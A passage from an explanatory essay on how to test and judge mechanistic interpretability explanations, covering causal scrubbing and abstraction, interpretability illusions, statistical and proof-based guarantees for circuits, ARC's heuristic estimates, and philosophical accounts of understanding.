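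Vague explanations pass causal scrubbing easily. An explanation in which everything in the network matters allows no replacements, so the network behaves normally and the explanation gets a perfect score. Causal scrubbing therefore has to be combined with a preference for explanations that allow many replacements, which is a form of compactness.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing uses replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas causal abstraction mostly uses replacements that should change it predictably. In causal abstraction, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm, specifies which network activity corresponds to each of its variables, and makes the same change to the algorithm and the network.

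Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesises that it first computes s = a + b, stores s in a particular group of units, and then adds c. On the inputs 1, 2 and 4, s is 3 and the answer is 7. On the inputs 5, 3 and 9, s is 8. To test the hypothesis, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 4, but gives the chosen units the activity they have on 5, 3 and 9. Making the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm replaces 3 with 8 and gives 8 + 4 = 12, so the network should also answer 12 if the units hold s. If they hold only a, it should answer 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

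Geiger (2025) describes many interpretability methods in these terms, including causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. But researchers who test the wrong groups of units may miss a structure that is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out. A later method, distributed alignment search, therefore learns which directions in the activity to swap. Mueller and colleagues found it the best of the methods they tested for locating a known variable.

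Accuracy also depends on which swaps the experimenter makes. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) took a network that reads handwritten digits and removed the half of one layer's 512 units whose activity varied least. He then swapped the remaining units at random between pairs of images, in both the original network and the reduced one. The two networks agreed on 99% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. So a figure of 99% accuracy for a simplified network means little unless we also know how large the changes were.

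### When the mapping does all the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the mapping between network and algorithm can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted mappings, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network. They also tested this on language models with random weights, which can't complete sentences. With flexible enough mappings, interchange intervention accuracy on the name task reached 100%.

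A powerful mapping between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables can do the computation itself. If a layer's activity differs for every input, the mapping can recover the input from it and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can produce activity that makes the network give the required answer. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer.

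The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the mappings, most often to linear ones, which can only rotate and rescale the activity. Cao and Yamins similarly required the mapping between a network and the brain it models to be no looser than the mapping between two animals' brains. But any such restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and the assumption may be false for some networks. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade the complexity of a mapping against its accuracy. One could count the bits needed to describe the mapping as part of the explanation's length, so that a mapping that did all the computation would add as many bits as the algorithm it imitates. That would penalise the worst cases, though the exact trade-off would still depend on the language chosen for the description.

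### Waking a dormant pathway

Linear mappings can mislead too. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that an intervention based on one can change the output as an explanation predicts, but do so by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Three hidden units are enough to see how. On an input x, their activity is

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ does any work. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero. Now suppose a researcher suspects that the average of h₁ and h₂ carries the input. This average is 0.5 when x = 1 and 2.5 when x = 5. The researcher runs the network on 1 and raises the average to 2.5, leaving the difference between the two units at 1. This makes h₁ equal to 3 and h₂ equal to 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The experiment looks like a complete success, since the network now behaves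 as if its input were 5. But it worked by switching on h₂, which never carries anything in normal operation.

Swapping the units one at a time exposes the mistake. Giving h₁ or h₂ its value from the other input leaves the output unchanged, while giving h₃ its value from that input changes the output to 5. Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in real language models, on both the name task and factual recall. They also gave an example in which a similar intervention found the right place, because earlier work on the circuit had shown where to look. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that some intuitively correct explanations also meet this definition of an illusion. Either way, producing the predicted output isn't enough. The intervention should also produce the kind of activity the network has on ordinary inputs.

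### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan consists of thousands of small volumes, each tested separately. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, 8,000 tests produce about eight. The apparent response disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

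Maxime Méloux and colleagues, whose XOR network had thousands of rival explanations, drew the comparison with their own field in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They pointed out that many methods, including sparse autoencoders and some that use interventions, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They argued that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do. One simple test is to apply the same method to a randomised network. If the resulting explanation scores as well as the original, the original score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. Sutter and colleagues, for example, obtained a perfect score on untrained models.

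Other controls randomise the connections or the labels. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This test is easy to pass, since most random sets of connections probably can't do the task at all. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a more demanding control, in which the researchers shuffle the labels within pairs of examples and repeat the whole process of selecting heads. Because any search finds something that looks good, this control shows how good the best result would look by chance. Passing it doesn't show that the selected heads are the only ones, or that the researchers have interpreted them correctly.

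### From "this part matters" to "this is what it does"

Neuroscientists have long seen interventions give clear results that suggested the wrong conclusion. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues reported that zebra finches recovered their song after permanent damage to a certain brain region, although temporarily silencing that region disrupts the song at once. The silencing result alone would suggest that the region produces the song. But sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that normally receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect is larger than the region's own contribution. In the name circuit, removing the name movers leads to the opposite error. They look almost useless because the backup heads take over.

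Hu and colleagues use this case to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, but several accounts of what the part does may predict the same change. To establish its role, researchers need an experiment for which the accounts predict different results.

Wang and colleagues did one on the subject inhibition heads. These heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name or its position. In ordinary sentences both signals point the same way, so silencing the heads can't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues instead gave the heads their output from altered sentences in which the two signals came apart. When only the position signal was wrong, the log odds fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When the position was right but the name was a random one, they fell only to 2.45. The results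 roughly follow

2.31 P + 0.99 N

where P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and N is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is right, random or reversed. The heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred. That is a claim about their role, and it could have turned out false.

Knowing what each part does is not enough to know how the parts depend on one another. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues studied mice that had to remember which movement to make during a short delay. Neural activity in the front of the motor cortex, in both hemispheres, predicted the coming movement. Each hemisphere might have held the plan independently, or each might have needed the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the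 end of the delay. A silenced hemisphere could not have recovered the plan if the two did not communicate, and if each had needed the other throughout, silencing one should have lost the plan in both. The results therefore suggest that either hemisphere can hold the plan and use the connection between them to restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown this, because the plan might have been restored from elsewhere in the brain.

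Hu and colleagues build these distinctions into a set of principles for inferring mechanisms. All findings depend on how they are measured, as Miller and colleagues showed for circuits. The choice of unit, whether neuron, feature, head or circuit, is a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can read task variables from the population of neurons even after excluding those that respond selectively to them. Information that researchers can read from a system may play no part in its behaviour. Much of the human visual system, for instance, carries information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that information predicts how the person will classify it. The next principles concern moving from a unit's relevance to its role, and from the roles of units to their organisation. The last principle is to look for the level of description that stays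 the same under new conditions.

The principles cover what kind of evidence each claim needs, but not how much. They are also easier to apply to artificial neural networks than to brains, because nobody can set a living neuron's activity to exactly what it was on another occasion.

### How many experiments are enough?

Any experiment uses a limited number of inputs, so a circuit's true score may differ from the measured one. If researchers fix the number of tests in advance, they can use standard statistics to calculate a margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1, about 740 tests are enough to be within 0.05 of the true average with 95% confidence. But people often check results during the experiment and stop when the results look good, which makes such margins too narrow. Asiaee uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. With the better of his two versions,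 102 tests were enough to establish that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90% of GPT-2 small's behaviour on the name task, while the cruder version needed 1,875. Asiaee adds that this shows only that the score is accurate, not that it measures the right thing.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask what experiments can establish about a circuit's size. They run the model on one sentence while giving a set S of heads their output from another sentence, with a different right answer. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the other sentence's answer. S is sufficient if swaps succeed more often than some threshold, such as 90%. The claim that a circuit of at most k heads suffices then means

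some set S with at most k heads has a success rate above 90%

while the claim that no smaller circuit suffices means

every set S with fewer than k heads has a success rate of at most 90%

One sufficient set, or witness, establishes the first claim, however many sets there are. The researchers can find it by any kind of search, as long as they test it on fresh data. The cost depends on how far its success rate is above the threshold. He and colleagues prove that, to keep the risk of a false claim below α, an experiment that is certain to establish a true claim needs on average at least

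ln(1/α) / D

tests, where D measures how much one test distinguishes the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α at 5%, a set with a success rate of 95% needs at least about 180 tests, and a set with a success rate of 91% needs at least about 5,200. Near the threshold, halving the gap makes the cost about four times as large.

They tried this on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, stating each claim and the number of tests they expected to need before testing it. They established 220 of 223 claims that no more than a given number of heads is needed. Each took between 32 and 45,000 tests, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The usual practice of measuring every candidate on the same batch of sentences and reporting the best does worse. With 100 sentences per candidate, it accepted claims that were false by half a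 percentage point 38% of the time, because the best of many results is usually partly luck.

To show that no smaller set of heads suffices, the researchers have to exclude every smaller set. Most sets are easy to exclude. A pair of heads with a 90% success rate, for example, would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. But excluding all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 tests, and excluding all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 because there are so many of them. A model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs and nearly 32 million sets of three, so showing that a circuit needs at least four heads would take tens of millions of tests, unless someone found a way to exclude many sets at once.

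He and colleagues nevertheless determined the exact size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from one family recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads for this, while a smaller one and a larger one each need exactly three, so accuracy does not indicate the size of the circuit.

The number of heads in a circuit depends on the kind of test. For the name task in GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that three heads are enough and that no pair is, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. Both results can be right, because three heads are enough to carry an answer from one sentence to another while the rest of the model works normally, but they could not work out the answer with the other heads silenced.

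## Can an explanation be checked by proof?

An experiment tests a circuit on the inputs that researchers chose, and statistics can extend the result only to other inputs of the same kind. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Running a network on all its inputs proves its accuracy, but most networks have far too many inputs for that. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. Other researchers later used this method to compare the rival accounts of the permutation networks.

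A compact proof has two parts. One is a program, the verifier V, which reads the network's weights and calculates a number b. The other is a theorem, which people prove once by hand, that b is never higher than the true accuracy of any network of that design:

b = V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

The explanation determines which shortcuts the verifier takes. A wrong explanation usually makes b low, but the inequality still holds. Someone who distrusts the explanation can therefore check the theorem, run the program and rely on the result.

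The ratio of b to the true accuracy indicates how faithful the explanation is, and the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs indicates how compact it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that improving one tends to worsen the other. A verifier that always returns zero needs no computation but is useless. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but requires the most computation.

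### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had a single attention head and no hidden layer of units. The 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs are few enough to run them all, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

The networks do this by giving larger numbers more attention. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 50, 40, 40, 40, nearly all the attention goes to 50, but if it is 50, 49, 49, 49, only about 53% does. The head then copies each number to the output in proportion to the attention it receives. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

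The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the input is 10, 30, 50, 20. Roughly speaking, a mixture of 10 and 30 can't pull the network's output away from 50 more than the worse of the two would alone. Gross and colleagues proved a version of this. If the network is right on every related input made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, it is right on the original. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the three numbers, and each choice has only a few cases to check.

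A second shortcut relies on the attention pattern. Numbers well below the largest receive very little attention, whatever the last number is, so the verifier can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one. It then has to go through only 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, instead of triples. Gross and colleagues devised 100 variants of this strategy, bringing the total to 102 strategies with the other two. For some of these, the table gives averages over the 151 networks.

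| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last strategy saves hardly any operations on networks this small, but would save more on larger ones.

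Regrouping the parts of a network can double the guarantee with almost no extra work. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. But a verifier that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can only guarantee a total of at least −10. Someone who knows that both parts depend on y can have the verifier add them together for each value of y and then take the lowest total, which is 0.

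The strategies also work on longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, running the model on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Checking triples took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

More faithful explanations gave higher guarantees for proofs of similar length. Some strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. The closer a network came to this, the higher its guarantee tended to be, and for one group of strategies this accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. Across all the strategies, however, those that used more understanding gave lower guarantees, because they also compressed more. Guarantees are therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when the proofs are of similar length.

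### When small errors add up

Checking pairs guarantees 70% accuracy for networks that are right more than 99.9% of the time. Gross and colleagues attribute much of this kind of gap to small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers, which they call structureless errors.

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is very close to a simple pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores, and its main component is about 620 times as large as the next. Each matrix is also close to a simple pattern, with small irregularities. Multiplying the matrices in full shows that these irregularities have little effect. A proof that needs less computation simplifies each matrix first, but then has to assume the irregularities combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the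 actual error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

An example with random numbers shows how quickly the gap grows. Take two tables of 100 rows and 100 columns, with every entry set to 1 or −1 by a coin toss, and multiply them as matrices. Each entry of the product is a sum of 100 terms, each 1 or −1. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum is typically about 10 in size, but it could be as large as 100. If four such tables are multiplied, a typical entry is about 1,000 in size and the largest possible is 1,000,000.

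Proving that the errors cancel generally requires doing the multiplication that the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why errors don't build up across the layers of a network. If so, better explanations alone won't solve the problem.

A high guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee near zero may only mean that the proof handled the errors badly. Two strategies guaranteed an average accuracy of only about 0.0003% on the same networks, although they used the same explanation as the strategies that did far better.

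### Addition by measuring areas

The networks that find the largest number have no hidden layer of units, which is usually the hardest part of a small transformer to compress. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied this layer in networks that add modulo 59. These differ from the network that adds modulo 113 because their attention heads always give the two numbers equal weight. The heads average the waves for a and b, and by a standard identity

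[cos(ωa) + cos(ωb)] / 2 = cos(ω(a−b)/2) · cos(ω(a+b)/2)

where ω is 2πk/59 for one of a few values of k. The result contains the sum a + b, but at half the frequency needed to score the candidate answers. The hidden layer has to double the frequency. Earlier researchers knew that it did so only because they had run it on every input, which compresses nothing.

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every unit works mainly with a single frequency. A unit shifts the wave by some angle φ, sets the negative part to zero, and passes the result to the candidates using a second wave shifted by 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral:

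∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a+b−c))

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, as in the method students learn for estimating areas. For these networks, this fills the gap that the frequency account had left in explaining how the units produce the trigonometry.

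The integral also shortens the proof. The error of a sum of rectangles depends on their widths and on how steeply the curve can rise or fall, so it is easy to bound. The verifier can bound it from the shifts and weights of the 512 units without testing all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues used this method to prove that the error is smaller than the quantity the layer computes, and found that their interpretation also fitted 150 other networks. Their guarantee covers the hidden layer's output but not the whole network's accuracy.

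Researchers wrote these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. It explores deriving proofs from a sparse crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but shares features across layers. If this works, an automated method would supply much of the explanation used to build the proof.

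### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues, whose six-component network showed how pruning can stop too early, instead used neural network verifiers. Engineers developed these programs to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. The simplest verifiers track the range of values a unit can take. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes ReLU(x − y) must output something between 0.1 and 0.5. Here too, the bounds can be overly cautious. The same method gives x − x a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Hadad and colleagues used a leading verifier with more refined bounds.

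They joined a circuit and the whole network into one larger network that feeds the same input to both, then had the verifier check whether the two outputs could ever differ by more than a tolerance δ. If the check succeeds, then

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a fixed distance of some chosen images. That covers infinitely many images, but none farther away.

A circuit's score can depend on how researchers silence the parts outside it, so a second guarantee covers those parts. Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit's output on the chosen images stays within the tolerance when the other parts take any activity values that inputs in a specified region could produce.

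The third guarantee concerns the circuit's size. The weakest version is that the circuit contains at least one essential component, and the strongest is that no smaller circuit would do. Stronger guarantees take more computation, and the algorithms let researchers choose how much to use.

In their experiments on image-recognition networks that are standard tests in verification research, circuits found in this way had much stronger guarantees than those from ordinary searches, which could disagree with the network after even tiny changes to an input. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers.

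In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower claims about transformers. They take one input, allow a limited range of changes to it, and bound what the attention heads can do within that range. They can certify, for example, that the same tokens keep receiving the most attention, or that attention stays concentrated on a few tokens. These claims concern the network's internal activity, whereas the other guarantees concern outputs.

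### Is the proven mechanism the real one?

One objection is that these proofs certify what a network or circuit does without showing that the proposed mechanism is the real one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* makes this point about both approaches, neither of which identifies a unique true circuit. The proof that runs every input is an extreme case, since it reveals nothing about the mechanism.

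Gross and colleagues can reply that a short proof with a good guarantee is hard to get without understanding the mechanism. They count the unexplained numbers that have to be looked up in each proof. There are about a billion when the proof runs every input, about 16,000 when it checks triples, and about 8,000 when it checks pairs. They also compare a proof to a silencing experiment that replaces the unexplained activity with the worst possible values instead of averages. If the network is still guaranteed to be right on 70% of inputs, the structure named in the explanation is enough to produce that much of the behaviour, whatever the rest of the network does.

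This is a good reply to the objection that the proofs show nothing about mechanisms. The verifier reads the actual weights, so it could not give a high guarantee by assuming a pattern of attention that the weights don't have. But an explanation can be enough to produce the behaviour without being the only one that is, because two explanations could use different facts about the same weights and both give good guarantees. A proof also doesn't test the words people use to describe the mathematics. If researchers renamed the "size" direction in the attention scores, the verifier would return the same number.

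Checking the intermediate steps as well as the output narrows the choice further. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out conditions that each step of an explanation should satisfy, and reports that the frequency account of addition modulo 113 satisfies them. The test sorts the network's internal values into categories, which removes variation that has no later effect. The paper warns that this sorting also makes the test less able to detect mistakes about what happens inside the network.

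### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. It argues that the basic difficulty is proving a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians have no reason to expect anything else. ARC proposes making the best estimate that assumes no structure except where someone has pointed it out, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. For the product of four random tables, this approach would estimate the typical size of an entry as 1,000, whereas a proof has to allow for 1,000,000.

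ARC produced a heuristic explanation of a network that finds the largest number, and the explanation's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike a proof, though, a heuristic explanation is wrong if the irregularities line up and nobody has noticed, so its estimate can be too high. ARC accepts that people may have to revise such conclusions, and hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure.

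To grade these explanations, ARC proposed surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a fact remains once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. The first counts the choices that had to come out a certain way for the explanation to work. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

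| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so it adds one bit to the total surprise. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or 0.415, bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the total by itself, but it is a step towards seeing that one half of the circuit negates the other. Seeing this reduces the surprise to zero, because a statement or its negation is always true.

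Surprise accounting is close to the two-part code used to measure compactness. Its two terms have the same units, so one can add them, unlike a compact proof's guarantee and the compute needed to verify it. Surprise accounting also allows that a behaviour may have no neat mechanism. If a network has memorised a list of facts and no other explanation has a lower total, ARC would accept a lookup table as a good enough explanation.

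Surprise accounting starts from a known fact, but people often want to find out whether a network will ever do something dangerous. ARC suggests first explaining the results of random tests, such as a failure rate below one in a million inputs, and then using the explanation to estimate the actual failure rate.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a standard for how good an explanation's estimate has to be. It must be at least as accurate as the estimate from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Knowing a network's structure should make it possible to beat random sampling, because structure can reveal very rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and detecting it by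 random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs altogether, and multiply the results.

ARC's formal version is the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the network's output, where x is a random input and c is a context that also varies. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of their length, and the context, and estimates the average of M over x. G may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

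average over c of [G(c) − average of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of [variance of M(c, x)]

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, G has to be as accurate as 10,000 runs. ARC included the context because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer. There are too many contexts for it to contain an answer for each, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

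ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, meaning that G deduces it from the network's structure rather than generalising from examples. ARC has no formal definition of this, but illustrates it with an estimator that starts with only a rough argument predicting an average of 0. If the estimator then runs 100 inputs and every output is 1, it may count those 100 outputs but may not extrapolate from them to the other inputs.

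The principle is a conjecture. In a second version, an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of compute comparable to training. Without something like this, a good explanation might exist but take too much compute to find.

### Results on random networks

By late 2025 ARC had methods that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random direction falls on the right side of every plane in a random set. It also had partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights was trained. A 2026 update from ARC, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, describes general methods for the purely random problems.

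The most complete result is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons without running them on any inputs. For example, suppose a unit adds two independent standard normal inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the average output after a ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 21,000 random inputs to estimate this to within about 1%.

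In later layers the totals are no longer exactly normal, so Wu and colleagues also use statistics called cumulants to track how the totals deviate from a normal distribution. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance, and all the higher ones are zero for a normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

They proved that for a fixed number of layers, and when the required accuracy is high enough, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem assumes that the units use polynomial functions instead of ReLU. They also ran experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, comparing the methods at the same number of operations. With two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling, and with four it was 10 to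 100 times smaller. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its running time on other steps.

The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many random runs would almost certainly contain no such event.

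Random networks have learned nothing, so there is no mechanism in them to explain. Trained networks have structure that the method would miss, and Wu and colleagues expect that finding it will require access to the training process. They used their estimates instead of sampled inputs to train a small network to imitate a random one, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

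Even if the approach worked for trained networks, it would lose part of the appeal of compact proofs, because ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check that the explanation is true. Training might select weights that are unusual in a way that has no short proof. An algorithm that had access to the training process could include this in the explanation, but the estimator would have to accept it without checking. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the algorithm that produces the explanations leads to accurate estimates on average. Requiring verifiable explanations would multiply the allowed computation by the size of the network, which ARC does not expect to be feasible. Outsiders could still compare the estimates with random sampling, but not for the rarest events, where sampling fails and the estimates would be most useful.

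## Does a good explanation have to be one that people understand?

A computer can check a proof about a network without anyone understanding how the network works, and ARC's estimators would use explanations that nobody reads. Whether these are good explanations depends partly on whether an explanation has to help people understand. Carl Hempel thought it didn't. A bad explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it, so he wanted science to judge explanations by logic and objective tests. Jaegwon Kim objected that people want explanations because they want to understand things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), interest in understanding grew after Henk de Regt distinguished it from the feeling of understanding. Philosophers have since proposed several accounts of what understanding is.

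### Grasping, using and reconstructing

On the simplest account, understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that grasping takes more than knowing. His example is a block that slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down and the slope pushes it at right angles to the surface, so the two forces add up to one that points down the slope. A student can learn by rote where to draw the arrow for the slope's push, and answer every exam question about slopes correctly, without seeing why a stationary slope should push on anything. For Strevens, students grasp this kind of force to the extent that they can recognise it when it occurs. By the same standard, people grasp the circles in the addition network if they could recognise circles in another network's weights.

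The philosopher Kareem Khalifa gives evidence a larger role because he treats checking an explanation as part of understanding it. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) sets out his three principles. Understanding why something happens requires a correct explanation. It improves as people learn more, including how different explanations of the same thing fit together. It also improves as their beliefs come closer to scientific knowledge, which requires comparing an explanation with its plausible rivals so carefully that they could not easily have been wrong. A reader who knew only the coset account of the permutation networks would therefore understand them less well than one who also knew why swapping the input weights could not support that account.

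De Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who follows the frequency account of the addition network can tell, without doing any arithmetic, that removing most of the frequencies will make the right answer harder to distinguish from some wrong ones. Nobody could predict this from the full trace without calculating. Intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge, so the same theory can become intelligible to them as they learn more.

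Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) connects understanding to description length. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a long logic proof word for word to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten a single step, he would have been lost. A logician remembers only the structure of the proof and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the rest. Wilkenfeld argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. With one formula and five frequencies, for instance, a person can approximately reconstruct all 1.4 million scores that the addition network gives.

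This account allows for degrees of understanding. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, can infer from the same explanation what probably happened and how he felt, so she understands his lateness better. The account also excludes zip files, because the compression must be a kind that a person can use.

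These philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Strevens's simple view and Khalifa's principles require a correct explanation, and Wilkenfeld includes accuracy in his definition, though he would remove it if given a good reason. De Regt thinks that scientists who want to understand a complex system often do better without a realistic description.

### Does a useful model have to be true?

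Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, supports de Regt with a case from brain-machine interfaces. These devices record neurons in the motor cortex and work out which way a person or animal intends to move, so that a computer can move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used a simple rule for this. Each neuron *i* has a preferred direction dᵢ, at which it fires most, and the predicted movement is the sum of these directions weighted by the firing rates rᵢ:

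movement = Σ rᵢ dᵢ

If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 40 impulses per second and one that prefers "left" fires at 10, the predicted movement is about 14 degrees to the left of straight down. Anyone can see roughly what the rule will predict before doing the calculation. But the rule assumes that each neuron's firing follows a cosine curve around its preferred direction and that the preferred directions are evenly spread, and both assumptions are false.

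Recurrent networks do the job faster and more accurately, and cope better when the neurons' responses vary from day to day. But their builders cannot describe in words how the trained network relates firing to movement. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in research on vision. Simple models that add up the light in different parts of a neuron's field of view work well for dots and bars but badly for photographs. Convolutional networks predict responses to natural scenes much better, but nobody can read off the function they have learned.

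She concludes that researchers have to trade prediction against understanding, and that better tools for analysing networks won't remove the trade-off. A trained network's equation, written out in full, would have so many terms that no neuroscientist could see how changing one would affect the result. She also concludes that understanding doesn't require truth, since the false models are the ones that people understand.

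Chirimuuta applies this argument only to networks that researchers use as mathematical tools. Because the units in those networks correspond to nothing in the brain, the networks fail Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement and are not mechanistic explanations. But she expects similar trade-offs wherever scientists have to predict a complicated system outside the laboratory.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she has confused two things. How easily scientists can understand a model differs from how much the model helps them understand the brain. Their example, with some numbers filled in, concerns a behaviour that depends on five factors:

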